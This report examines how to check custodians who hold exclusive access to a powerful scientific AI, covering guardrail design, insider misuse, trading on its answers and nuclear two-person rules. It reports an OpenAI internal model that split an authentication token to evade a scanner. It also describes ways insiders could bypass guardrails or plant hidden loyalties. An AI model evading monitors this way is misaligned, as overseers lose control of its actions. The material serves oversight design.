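# Checks on Custodians Who Hold Exclusive Access to a Powerful Scientific AI

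## What the custodian controls, and who could misuse it

Some AI systems never reach the public because their developers judge open use too dangerous. One institution, the custodian, then keeps the system, decides who may use it, and sees its answers before anyone else. The term "custodian" also covers the institution's staff, leaders and directors. Custody keeps the system away from outsiders such as terrorists, but it also gives a small group exclusive access, meaning the use of a system, or of a stronger version of it, that nobody else has. Anyone in that group could use the system to cause harm or for private gain. Nuclear forces, intelligence agencies and banks faced versions of this problem long before AI companies did, and many of the checks that people now propose for AI (two-person rules, usage logs, outside audits, oversight boards) have been used there.

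### The scientific predictor

The problem is easiest to see in a scientific predictor, an AI system that answers questions about the world with explanations and probabilities and pursues no goals of its own. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out a design for one, which they call Scientist AI. It has two parts. A world model takes in observations and generates theories that could explain them, written as statements of cause and effect and weighted by how probable each one is. An inference machine then takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability that Y is true given X. In symbols, with T standing for a theory:

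P(Y | X) = Σ_T P(Y | X, T) · P(T | data)

Each theory makes its own forecast, and the machine averages the forecasts, giving more weight to theories that fit the evidence better. The full sum is usually too large to compute, so a neural network approximates it. A chemist might ask whether a compound will block a certain enzyme, get back a probability of 0.7, and then ask for the reasons and the reasons behind those.

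Scientist AI keeps no memory between questions, so asking the same question twice gives the same result. Bengio and colleagues argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, means of acting on the world, and goal-directedness, which they define as a preference for one outcome over another. Scientist AI has intelligence, but its only action is to output a probability, and its training gives it no preference among outcomes. When Goldman (2026) interviewed Bengio in January 2026 for *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, was still researching how to build the system.

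The predictor is passive, but access to it is restricted because people can act on its answers. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge two kinds of misuse. A user could exploit its theories and inferences directly, to design a biological weapon, improve an explosive, write propaganda for particular groups of voters or work out how best to suppress an opposition. Or a user could turn the predictor into an agent by running it inside a loop of ordinary software, called scaffolding. The program prompts the predictor for what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out the answer with whatever tools it has, adds the results to the next prompt, and repeats. The predictor still only estimates probabilities, while the operator's program holds the goal and the memory.

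Building an AI without goals removes the danger that worries Bengio most, which is that a machine will deceive its makers or resist shutdown for its own purposes. But its operator could still misuse it, and the lack of goals may even remove a safeguard. A system that refused to help a poisoner because it opposed poisoning would have a preference about the world, and the design leaves such preferences out. A pure predictor therefore has no disposition to refuse its operator or report him.

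This seems to lose very little, because a trained refusal lasts only as long as the custodian wants it to. Companies train today's assistants to refuse harmful requests, but they also keep "helpful-only" versions for research, which comply with anything. This narrows the gap between a predictor and an ordinary assistant. In both cases the dependable checks have to come from filters around the system, the people who run it, and institutions with some hold over those people. Bengio and colleagues write that technical solutions alone can mitigate none of these risks, and they also call for legislation, regulation, legal incentives and treaties. Bengio told Goldman that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that LawZero would face hard decisions about how to stop its work from becoming "a tool of domination". LawZero had just appointed a board partly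 for this purpose.

### The guardrail, and who can switch it off

The technical safeguard is a second copy of Scientist AI that estimates the probability that answering a question, or releasing the first copy's answer, would lead to harm. If that probability exceeds a fixed threshold, the user gets no answer. Because safety rules are vague, Bengio and colleagues have the guardrail generate plausible readings of the rule, estimate the chance that the output violates at least one of them, and block the output if that chance is too high. They also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, which a second copy is.

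The guardrail could work well against most users because it doesn't get tired, has no career to protect, and applies the same threshold to a director as to a trainee. But whoever sets the threshold can raise it, and whoever writes the safety rule that the guardrail interprets can change the rule. An engineer who can send questions directly to the first copy bypasses the guardrail, as does anyone who has the model's files and a computer large enough to run them. Because it screens for harm, the guardrail would also let through most questions whose answers would only make the asker rich.

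The design's lack of memory creates a subtler weakness. A guardrail that sees one question at a time can pass twenty harmless-looking questions that add up to a weapon. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in 2026 with a model that it used only internally and had built to work alone for long periods. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) recounts that after a scanner blocked the model's attempt to use an authentication token, the model split the token into two fragments and reassembled it later, so the scanner never saw it whole. OpenAI paused internal access, built a monitor that follows the whole session, and then restored limited access. A patient human could do the same with questions to a predictor, and a similar remedy would be to give the guardrail the asker's history. That requires a complete record of past use, which somebody inside the institution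 keeps.

### Who could misuse it

An insider is anyone with authorised access, from a technician to the chief executive. It makes more sense to rank insiders by how many safeguards each could remove than by technical skill, which would probably put the researcher first. From fewest safeguards to most, the order is the technician, the researcher, the administrator, the executive, and the institution as a whole.

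A technician who keeps the machines running might ask a few questions outside the normal channels, or copy the model's files, and the copy would have no filter. But he would be breaking the rules on equipment that colleagues watch, and he may not know what to do with a dangerous answer. A researcher would know, and has legitimate reasons to ask alarming questions all day, which makes an illegitimate one hard to spot. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a study by the safety organisation Apollo Research of how AI companies use their own unreleased systems, lists what a rogue employee might do. He could misuse the system directly, use the next generation of systems for his own ends, or tamper with training data so that later models keep a hidden loyalty to him. The last is the worst because the loyalty would remain after he left the company.

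The administrator has a different kind of power because he controls the settings under which everyone else works: accounts, thresholds, logs, and the standing instructions that precede each user's request. Stix and colleagues point out that an employee who can edit those instructions could tell a system to always act in his own interest. They cite a report that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, was at one point instructed to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI engineer seemingly confirmed the report. Grok 3 was a public product, but few people would be in a position to notice similar tampering with a restricted predictor. A doctored background statement in every question could skew the probabilities that the custodian's own directors rely on.

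The executive can change the rules, so he does not need to evade them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make the most developed argument for this in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They write about the seizure of a state, but the steps they describe also apply to lesser abuses. They argue that as capabilities become more dangerous, companies will restrict access to them, even among their own employees. Those restrictions may not bind a chief executive, who has enormous power over the company and could demand unrestricted access without monitoring. He could give respectable reasons for this: security, his own productivity, or a reduction in the company's legal liability, since a court can demand logs. Employees who objected would find it hard to stop him.

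Automating AI research could reduce the number of people who know what a company's strongest models can do. At present many researchers need those models to do their jobs, so they know the models' capabilities and roughly what the models are doing. Once AI systems can carry out the research themselves, a company may no longer need those researchers, and access could narrow to a few senior leaders, who could then conceal how capable the systems had become. Davidson and colleagues emphasize that replacing people with obedient software would also remove a check on leaders, because officials, soldiers and corporate whistleblowers have often refused or exposed what their superiors wanted.

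This argument is a forecast based on incentives and a chief executive's formal powers, and Davidson and colleagues make no claim about how many leaders would want to abuse such access. They assume AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons design and cyber attack. Misusing a bare predictor would also involve more witnesses than their scenario does, because people would still have to build the weapon or run the campaign it describes, at least until someone adds the scaffolding that makes it an agent. The concern about monitoring is harder to dismiss because it requires only a leader who finds the logs inconvenient, not superhuman AI. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards. They put more trust in safeguards that no leader can remove alone, such as government oversight, and in settling the rules before anyone has a clear opportunity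 to abuse the system.

The highest-level potential misuser is the institution as a whole. When the executives approve a use, the researchers carry it out and the directors have no objection, nobody inside has broken a rule and nothing triggers an internal check. The use may still go against the purpose for which the institution holds the system. Only outsiders can then object, and they know only what the institution tells them.

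### What companies already keep to themselves

No system in use today is a pure predictor, but companies already hold capabilities that the public lacks. Acharya and Delaney write in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems* that developers use their most powerful systems internally for months before release, which makes those systems a prime target for theft, misuse and sabotage. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before the public did.

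OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model is the clearest case so far. On 8 September 2026 the company published an internal system's proof that the equations of fluid motion can break down in finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the question as unresolved for roughly 90 years. The mathematics is harmless, and the dispute was over how OpenAI came to use the model on that problem. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company launched the effort after hearing rumours on 1 September that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and its agents had a solution four days later. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems for almost a year with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, a rival company. They had put their drafts into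 Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Buckmaster says he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, and he got no answer when he asked again about training.

That is one party's account, and it does not show that OpenAI used the drafts. An outsider would need OpenAI's own records to settle the matter. If OpenAI did use the drafts, every technician and researcher involved may have had permission.

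In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts from an evaluation in which it gave its unreleased model roughly 4,000 problems. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company says it is working to release the model responsibly but has given no date. An advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to publish such results promptly and to disclose the model, prompts and computing power behind them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. OpenAI gave estimates of the computing power and statistics on the problems attempted. Later that month it announced a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, but withheld all 1,147 pages and chose who would see them first. Five physicists are deciding what to do with the proof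 and want to be convinced that it is correct before they release it, which is a fair reason. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports mathematicians' reply that secrecy makes needless errors more likely and risks an illusion of progress.

Models capable of cyber attack give custodians stronger reasons to restrict access, and a stronger temptation to misuse it. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and exploit software flaws on its own, too dangerous for general release. It limited access to its own staff, a small set of customers and, through Project Glasswing, selected companies that maintain critical software, so that defenders could repair flaws before attackers had similar tools. In September OpenAI similarly restricted the full cyber capabilities of its GPT-6 Astra model to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in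 *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Custodians also use such models themselves. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026) mentions that Anthropic spent $100,000 running Mythos Preview in search of weaknesses in cryptography, and found some. Anthropic made the finding public, but a custodian with worse intentions could have kept it secret without outsiders knowing there was anything to ask about.

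### What a check has to do

Any check on these people must ensure four things. Someone other than the asker, or a rule the asker cannot alter, must approve each use before it happens. A record must show who asked what, when, under which authority, and what the system answered. Someone who understands the record and has nothing to gain from finding no misuse must review it. And someone must be able to punish misuse by withdrawing access, dismissing the offender or sending the case to a prosecutor.

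The four jobs depend on one another. Without a record, nobody can hold the approver to account, and a record deters misuse only if people think someone reads it. The predictor's guardrail does the authorising, but only while its settings stay unchanged. A well-run custodian can do all four jobs with its own staff if the concern is misuse by a technician. But a chief executive may appoint the approver, control the log, employ the reviewer and sign the dismissals, so at least some of the jobs need to belong to people the chief executive cannot remove. If the concern is misuse by the institution as a whole, those jobs need to belong to people who do not work there.

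## How insiders could profit from the system's answers

An insider can use a scientific predictor to make money more easily than to develop a weapon, because the guardrail screens only for harm. Much of an answer's value comes from having it before everyone else, so the exclusive access that the custodian keeps for safety is also a commercial advantage. Using that advantage for private gain, or for the custodian's gain against its stated purpose, is self-dealing.

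### What an early answer is worth

Suppose that a small drug company has a single product in a clinical trial. Each of its shares will be worth 100 dollars if the trial succeeds and 20 dollars if it fails. Investors think the two outcomes equally likely, so the share trades at 60. An insider asks the predictor, which puts the chance of success at 90 percent. If p is the chance of success, the share's expected value is

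V = 100p + 20(1 − p)

The formula gives 60 when p is 0.5 and 92 when p is 0.9, so the insider can pay 60 dollars for something worth 92 on average, an expected gain of 53 percent. This assumes that the predictor is well calibrated (events it gives a 90 percent chance happen about nine times in ten) and that his buying does not push up the price.

The trader still loses two thirds of his money one time in ten. If he buys the same number of shares in ten such companies, whose trials are independent, he loses money overall only if fewer than five trials succeed, which happens about once in 7,000 attempts. If the market's even odds were right, the same purchases would lose money 38 percent of the time. A single profitable trade proves little, so an investigator would want to compare a run of trades with the questions the trader had asked.

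An insider can earn a higher return on call options than on the shares themselves. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a given date. The right to buy this share at 60 dollars pays 40 dollars if the trial succeeds and nothing if it fails, so the market would sell it for about 20 dollars. The insider would value it at 36 dollars, a gain of 80 percent. He could get the same return on a prediction market, where customers buy contracts that pay one dollar if a stated event happens. A contract on this trial would cost 50 cents and be worth 90 cents to him. Lawyers have begun to worry about insider trading on these markets. Kotlarsky, Lipson and Reeves (2026) note in *How Drug Trial Prediction Markets Pose Insider Trading Risks* that insider-trading law has traditionally dealt with people who trade securities.

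The insider profits at the expense of the people who sell to him at 60. The profit also gives him a reason to delay publication until he has finished buying and, if he has a say in the published figure, to distort it.

### Bets, patents and rivals

OpenAI dismissed an employee in early 2026 after investigating the use of confidential company information to trade on prediction markets, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relays reporting by *Wired*. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Separately, the analytics firm Unusual Whales identified 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on events connected with OpenAI. Thirteen new accounts bet more than $309,000 in the hours before the company unveiled its web browser. Another new account made over $16,000 by betting that Sam Altman would return after the board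 removed him as chief executive in November 2023.

Suspicious timing doesn't prove that company insiders placed the bets, since the accounts are anonymous and suppliers, investors and journalists can also hear of a launch early. Analysts could spot the pattern only because Polymarket, the prediction market used, runs on a public blockchain, while ordinary share-dealing accounts are private. To place these bets, someone needed to know only one company's plans, but a person with a strong predictor could bet on anything for which a market offers a contract.

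An insider does not need to trade if he can steer a discovery to a firm he cares about. A researcher who learns that a compound will probably block an enzyme could tell a friend's start-up, which would run the confirming experiment and file the patent. The patent would reveal little about where the idea came from.

A custodian can favour an affiliated firm openly. Google DeepMind developed AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins bind to other molecules, with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Demis Hassabis runs both DeepMind and Isomorphic. When DeepMind announced the model in May 2024, it gave outside scientists a free website for non-commercial work, with a daily cap on predictions. They had to choose from a short list of small molecules, so they could not enter their own drug candidates. Isomorphic could use the full model to design drugs,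 and that January it had signed deals with Eli Lilly and Novartis worth 82.5 million dollars up front. Pushmeet Kohli, who led DeepMind's scientific research, said the company had to balance scientists' access against Isomorphic's ability to pursue commercial drug discovery. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter protesting that the journal *Nature* had published the paper without the code. DeepMind released the code that November and offered the trained model to academics on request, but kept the ban on commercial use.

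Alphabet had paid for the research, and a company may favour its own subsidiary. The arrangement would be self-dealing only if DeepMind had held the system for a wider purpose that the arrangement betrayed. Isomorphic's advantage over outsiders also shrank, because by the end of 2024 other groups had released similar models licensed for commercial use. A custodian whose system is too dangerous for others to build would face no such competition. Outsiders also could not easily tell whether it banned commercial use for safety or to help its affiliate.

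Answers about rivals and regulators are even harder to trace. A custodian could ask which of a competitor's products will fail, how low a supplier will go in a negotiation, or which arguments would persuade the officials who are investigating it. It could then act on the answer by cancelling a project, holding out for a better price or rewriting a legal brief. None of this would leave a suspicious trade for a market regulator to investigate.

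### The cotton leak of 1905

The US Department of Agriculture faced nearly the same problem more than a century ago, when its cotton crop estimates moved prices as soon as they came out. Three officials of its Bureau of Statistics settled the figures and could leave the building before the release. According to the department's own history, *Safeguarding America's Agricultural Statistics* (Allen 2007), one of them, E. S. Holmes, would meet his partner in New York, a cotton trader named Louis Van Riper, and tell him the number so that he could trade on it.

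Rumours of insider trading circulated in 1904. John Hyde, the bureau's chief, did not believe it was possible, but he ordered that none of the three leave the work area before publication. Holmes and Van Riper got around the order with a code based on a window blind. They guessed the figure in advance, and Holmes set the blind at the middle of the window if the guess was about right, and higher or lower if it was not.

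The scheme came out by accident. On 2 June 1905, after Holmes had signalled the figures, a colleague asked for them to be reconsidered, and the officials changed them. Van Riper, who had already traded on the old ones, lost some 20,000 to 30,000 dollars. He sent a telegram denouncing the report as fraudulent, and in explaining why, revealed that he had known the original figures beforehand. By then the partners had reportedly made several hundred thousand dollars.

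The department dismissed Holmes, but prosecutors struggled because no law against insider trading existed. *Holmes Not Convicted*, a newspaper article of the time, reports that the jury failed to agree after almost 26 hours. Holmes eventually paid a fine of 5,000 dollars. Both chambers of Congress passed, without dissent, a bill to make such leaks a crime. Negotiators from the two chambers then sent back a final text that also covered members of Congress, wording that the bill's own sponsor had inserted. House members objected to this and shelved the bill by 107 votes to 66.

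Holmes may have corrupted the figures as well as leaked them. The June report showed an 11.4 percent fall in the area planted with cotton, and Allen cites some evidence that Holmes had pushed for a smaller fall. The department issued a correction in August. A custodian's staff could do similar damage if they bet on an answer they also help prepare for publication.

Willet Hays, the assistant secretary who took over from Hyde, replaced the fixed panel of three with a board whose members changed from report to report. Each member made his own estimate before the group compared them, which made it harder for one man to skew the result. Officials locked the doors, disconnected the telephones and drew the curtains until the report was released. Reports from agents in the states stayed in a box with two locks and two sets of keys until the doors were locked.

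The department still calls this procedure a lock-up, and a farmer could tour it on a release day in August 2024 (AgriNews, 2024). By 1985, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Futures Traders Could Reap Fortune With a Leak of Crop Estimates*, staff wired the window shades shut, swept the rooms for listening devices and cut the computer links, while armed police guarded the doors. The article reports that the 1905 leak was, by all accounts, the last breach. Eighty years without a known breach is good evidence that the method works, but a leak that nobody noticed would not appear in that record, and Holmes's was discovered only because his partner complained.

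### The Federal Reserve in 2021

The US Federal Reserve had a weaker system for its own officials. In September 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Robert Kaplan, president of the Dallas Fed, had made a series of share trades of more than $1 million each in 2020, when the Fed was rescuing financial markets. Eric Rosengren, president of the Boston Fed, had traded in property investment funds while the Fed was buying mortgage securities. Both announced that month that they would leave, Rosengren citing his health. The vice chair, Richard Clarida, had moved between $1 million and $5 million from a bond fund into share funds on 27 February 2020, the day before the Fed's chair said it was ready to support the economy. Clarida left in January 2022, shortly before his term ended.

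The Fed's inspector general later concluded that the trades broke no trading law or rule, though he criticised how Kaplan's and Rosengren's trades looked. The rules had therefore permitted too much, and although the officials had listed the trades on disclosure forms, the forms drew little attention until a newspaper asked for them.

Under rules the Fed adopted in February 2022, senior officials may no longer buy individual shares, bonds, cryptocurrencies or funds that track a single industry, and may not trade options. They may still buy broad funds, but must give 45 days' notice of a purchase or sale, obtain approval, hold what they buy for at least a year, and not trade in periods of financial stress. The notice period provides much of the protection. If the drug trial in the example above reports in 30 days, an insider who gives notice today cannot buy until after the news is out.

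### What US law forbids

The United States has no general law against trading with better information than the other side. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule issued under it, forbid deception in connection with buying or selling securities. Courts have based insider-trading law on that ban, so every case requires proof that the trader deceived someone.

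Under the classical theory, the victims of insider trading are a company's own shareholders, to whom its directors and employees owe a duty of trust. A director breaches that duty by buying their shares while hiding important news about the company. The theory does not cover outsiders. In 1980 the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Vincent Chiarella, a printer who had worked out the names of takeover targets from documents he was typesetting and bought their shares. He owed the sellers no duty, so his silence did not defraud them. A custodian's employee who trades shares in an unrelated drug company normally owes its shareholders no duty either, so the theory would not cover him.

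Misappropriation theory closes some of that gap by treating the source of the information as the victim. James O'Hagan was a partner in a law firm whose client was planning to buy the food company Pillsbury. He bought Pillsbury shares and options and made more than $4.3 million. He owed no duty to Pillsbury's shareholders, but in *United States v. O'Hagan* (1997) the Supreme Court held that he had deceived his firm and its client by secretly using information they had entrusted to him, and that this was enough for securities fraud.

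*SEC v. Panuwat* extended the idea to trading shares in a related company, which lawyers call shadow trading. Matthew Panuwat ran business development at Medivation, a drug company that a larger firm was about to buy. According to the law firm Proskauer, he bought call options in another drug company, Incyte, seven minutes after Medivation's chief executive emailed about the deal. The SEC argued that news of the sale was also relevant to the value of similar companies. A jury found him liable in April 2024. The trial judge upheld the verdict and ordered him to pay the maximum penalty of $321,197.40, three times his profit, but declined to ban him from running a public company. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Justice Department brought no criminal case.

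Panuwat appealed, and much of the argument concerns one sentence in Medivation's policy. The sentence barred staff from using inside information to trade in "another publicly traded company", and gave a list that included collaborators, customers and competitors. Panuwat says the list was complete and Incyte was not on it. According to Akin's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026), a law firm's account of the hearing on 11 June 2026, one of the three judges called the SEC's reading a "stretch". Another thought any evidence that the two companies competed would save the verdict. Akin's lawyers doubt that Panuwat can win more than a new trial. Law360's running list of the case, *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Panuwat*, shows nothing after that hearing. If the verdict stands, the Ninth Circuit will be the first federal appeals court to accept the theory,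 according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider "Shadow" Theory of Insider Trading*.

The Commodity Exchange Act applies similar rules to prediction markets, though courts have little experience with them. In May 2026 prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer living in Switzerland, alleging that he made more than $1.2 million on Polymarket by using unpublished data on the year's most popular searches. He allegedly first bet on the rapper Kendrick Lamar to top the list, then placed new bets when internal figures showed the singer D4vd ahead. WCBI's *Google employee charged with using confidential search data to make $1.2 million* (2026), an Associated Press story, quotes Google as saying that he found the data with "a tool available to all employees". Looking at the data was therefore not unusual, and investigators had to trace his cryptocurrency payments.

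Spagnuolo's lawyers moved to dismiss the charges in September. His defence is essentially that he was gambling, as Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026) reports. Law360's *Prediction Market Case Will Test US Insider Trading Reach* says the case may clarify how far the Act extends to trading abroad. That would matter to a custodian with staff in several countries.

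### When the custodian approves the trade

Misappropriation wrongs the source of the information, which for the predictor's answers is usually the custodian. A technician who secretly trades on those answers deceives his employer, and *O'Hagan* covers him. His position changes if the custodian's policy permits the trade or a director with authority approves it. The Supreme Court said in *O'Hagan* that someone who tells the source he plans to trade has not deceived it, although he may still have breached a duty of loyalty under state law. Panuwat relies on the same logic. Bloomberg Law's *SEC's Novel 'Shadow Trading' Case Lacked Key Piece, Exec Says* (2025) summarises his brief as arguing that Medivation's policy allowed the trades, so he had no duty to refrain.

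The trial court's reasoning in Panuwat would help against an employee who exploits a loosely worded policy. Patterson Belknap's *Shadow Trading Conviction Draws Maximum Penalty* reports that the judge did not require the SEC to show that Panuwat knew Medivation prohibited the trades, since Medivation had entrusted him with the information and he had used it for himself. But that reasoning fails when the employer approved the trades, because the employee has not abused its trust.

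A custodian that trades for its own account is in an even stronger legal position, because it cannot deceive itself. In 1986 an appeals court upheld the conviction of a *Wall Street Journal* columnist who had leaked his forthcoming articles to traders. The judges remarked that the newspaper itself might have been able to trade lawfully on those articles, but that concern for its reputation would probably stop it. In 2016 a security company, MedSec, took flaws it had found in St. Jude Medical's heart devices to an investment firm, Muddy Waters, which bet against St. Jude's shares and then published the findings. The shares fell about 5 percent that day. St. Jude sued for defamation, but the SEC brought no insider-trading case against either firm. A custodian whose model finds software flaws in listed companies could do what MedSec did repeatedly.

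Existing law does restrict some trading on the system's answers. If a drug company uploads confidential trial data with its question, a custodian that trades on the answer may be deceiving the company as a source of the information, which can make the trade illegal. A separate SEC rule bans most trading on secret news of a takeover bid once the bidder has taken substantial steps, whether or not the trader deceived anyone. Donors or investors who relied on a custodian's promise not to trade might sue for fraud. Since 2010, US law has also barred federal employees from using non-public government information to trade commodity contracts for personal gain, so staff of a government custodian would face tighter limits than staff of a private one. But a private custodian that uses public data and its own model to forecast another firm's trial, and then buys that firm's shares, probably breaks no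 insider-trading law.

Profits from trading on the system's answers would give the custodian a motive to go on calling the system dangerous after the danger had passed, because that danger is the reason others may be barred from buying or building one. Some economists would see nothing wrong with the trading, since hedge funds also pay analysts to know more than the market, and their trades move prices closer to what shares are worth. Here, the 60-dollar share would move towards 92, and capital would flow to a drug that probably works. But any fund can hire better analysts, while the custodian has the only copy of the system.

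### Remedies

Lock-ups have the best record, and they suit some of the predictor's work. The National Agricultural Statistics Service reserves them for particularly sensitive reports, such as forecasts of a crop still in the field, according to its *Questions and Answers about Statistical Reporting Procedures*. These reports have a fixed release time and need only a few people for part of a day. A custodian could handle questions about trials, harvests and central-bank decisions similarly, running them in one session behind locked doors and publishing all the answers at a set hour. It could not do this with a researcher's unscheduled question about a compound that nobody will announce for a year.

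For everyday use, a trading ban is more practical. Banks forbid staff to trade the shares of listed companies the bank knows something about, but a list won't work here because the predictor can answer questions about any company. The Fed's approach, which forbids all individual securities and allows broad funds with notice, fits better. The ban would have to cover options, prediction markets and spouses' accounts, and *Panuwat* shows that its wording needs care. According to the law firm Venable (2025), Microsoft has amended its policy to cover any "economically linked" company, while many other companies waited to see what the SEC would do. The custodian's own investments need the same restriction, because otherwise the institution could still make the profits its staff are denied.

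The ban should also cover external auditors, since they will read the answers. A KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over bets on companies that the firm audits (Tupikova, 2026, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*). No ban can stop an insider from tipping off a friend, so the auditors should also compare the usage record with unusual trades.

Sealed and dated predictions help show what the custodian knew and when. The custodian runs each market-sensitive answer through a hash function, which turns a text into a short string of characters. Changing a single letter gives a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the text. The custodian publishes the string at once and the answer later, and anyone can check that the two match. The custodian must add random characters before hashing, or an outsider could hash every likely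 answer ("90 percent", "91 percent") until one matched. Sealing doesn't prevent trades, but it exposes a custodian that withheld an answer for three months while its investments did unusually well. A dishonest custodian could seal two opposite forecasts and reveal only the convenient one, so an auditor has to check the seals against the full usage record.

A conflict register lists the shareholdings, directorships, patents and family ties of everyone with access, so that a researcher with a stake in a company doesn't handle questions about it. It costs little and deals with cases such as a friend's start-up better than a trading ban does. But like the Fed's disclosure forms, it depends on honest entries and on somebody reading them. Executives are the hardest case because they may control who reads the register, so the directors' own duties matter more there.

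If the custodian is an American charity, tax law bars its earnings from going to insiders and requires any private benefit to others to be incidental to its purpose. An executive who sells the charity's discovery to his own company for less than it is worth owes a tax of 25 percent of the excess benefit, rising to 200 percent if he does not correct it in time. These rules apply even when the board approved the sale, which is where insider-trading law is weakest. They would probably not stop the charity from investing its endowment on the predictor's advice, because the charity would keep the profits. They would not apply to a for-profit company such as Alphabet.

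## Two-person control in nuclear forces and secret agencies, and how it failed

Trading bans and conflict registers do little to stop an insider who wants to cause harm rather than make money. The check with the longest record against such insiders is the two-person rule, which requires a second qualified person to approve or be present whenever someone acts on a critical item. The US armed forces have applied it to nuclear weapons for more than half a century, and secret agencies have applied it to cipher keys and computer systems. No one is known to have fired an American nuclear weapon without orders, but investigators have documented several cases in which the second person was asleep, mistaken or complicit.

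### How nuclear surety works

The protections around American nuclear weapons are collectively called surety. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a Department of Defense handbook chapter, a weapon must always detonate on its target when the president authorises it, and never at any other time. The department considers the two-person rule its most important security procedure.

Under the U.S. Air Force's *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013), commanders mark out no-lone zones, where at least two authorised people must be present for any task. Both must have passed a reliability screening, completed safety training and been assigned to that task. Each must also be able to promptly detect an incorrect act by the other, so someone who doesn't understand the work can't serve as the second person. A violation occurs as soon as a lone person has the opportunity to tamper with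 a weapon, even if they don't. Team members must stop an unauthorised act at once and report it.

Several smaller provisions keep the two people from being too close or too inexperienced. The guard who controls entry to a zone can't form a team with someone inside it, and neither can two people who have only interim certification form one. The people who apply the tamper-evident seals don't store or keep count of them. A team may depart from the two-person rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people or a weapon, but a war exercise doesn't qualify.

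Screening for nuclear duty starts with a security investigation, a medical evaluation, a check of the person's file and qualifications, and an interview. Superiors then re-evaluate people periodically and remove anyone whose judgement they doubt.

According to U.S. Air Force doctrine, coded locks called permissive action links block the arming or firing of a weapon until someone enters an authorised code. Commanders can split a code between people so that nobody holds all of it. In a Minuteman missile field, two officers share an underground control centre that operates ten missiles. To launch, both must turn keys or switches at the same moment, and these are too far apart for one person to work. Normally a crew in another centre must also send the same command.

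A coded lock protects only as well as the people who set its code want it to. Bruce Blair, a launch officer in the 1970s who became a critic of the missile force, claimed that Strategic Air Command kept the Minuteman codes at eight zeros until 1977 so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that no such code had ever enabled a Minuteman missile. The dispute is unresolved, but the motive Blair described is plausible because the command's main job was to be able to launch quickly.

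The two-person rule is meant to stop a single person who is disturbed, bribed or mistaken, but it can't stop two people who agree. Suppose one officer in a hundred would misuse a weapon if he could. If he needs a partner's help, and the two officers' honesty is independent, the chance that both are willing falls to one in 10,000. But this assumes that an honest partner always pays attention. If he fails to look half the time, the chance of misuse is about one in 200, half what it would be with no partner.

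The partner must also be able to tell what the other person is doing. This is harder with software, because it is easier to see a colleague reach for the wrong switch than to tell what a line of his code will do. The Department of Defense, whose current rules are the *DoD Nuclear Weapon Systems Surety Program* (2024), has warned that the digital technology in newer weapon systems could introduce cyber vulnerabilities.

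### The flight from Minot

On 29 August 2007 a team at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota towed two pylons, each holding six cruise missiles, out to a B-52 bomber. The missiles were supposed to be flown without warheads to Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana. One pylon still carried six nuclear warheads, and the bomber took off with them the next morning.

The mistake began with outdated paperwork. According to the Defense Science Board's *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008), staff had decided to send a different pylon because some of its components were closer to expiry. They prepared that one, but their daily working documents still listed the original, whose warheads nobody had removed.

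Procedure required four groups in turn to verify what the missiles contained, and any of them could have caught the error. The crew that opened the storage building should have shone a flashlight through a small window in each missile, a job that takes about 45 minutes. *Commander Directed Report of Investigation* (Raaberg, 2007), the Air Force's own inquiry, found that the building had been open for only 22 minutes when the pylon left. Nobody on the team noticed that the armed pylon lacked the paper signs that were on the inert one. The tow crew and the crew chief at the aircraft didn't verify the payload either. The B-52's radar navigator was supposed to check all twelve missiles, but he looked at only one, on the inert pylon.

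Other staff also had the information they needed. The controller who authorised the move could have looked up the pylon's status on his computer, but his supervisor had never trained him to. A maintenance chief told a colleague by telephone that her shop had not prepared that pylon, and he promised to call back. The first schedule he checked did not list the pylon, but a man at the storage building told him it was the wrong schedule. Another schedule and a whiteboard seemed to confirm this, and he did nothing more. Raaberg was sure that the chief would have stopped the operation if her colleague had called back.

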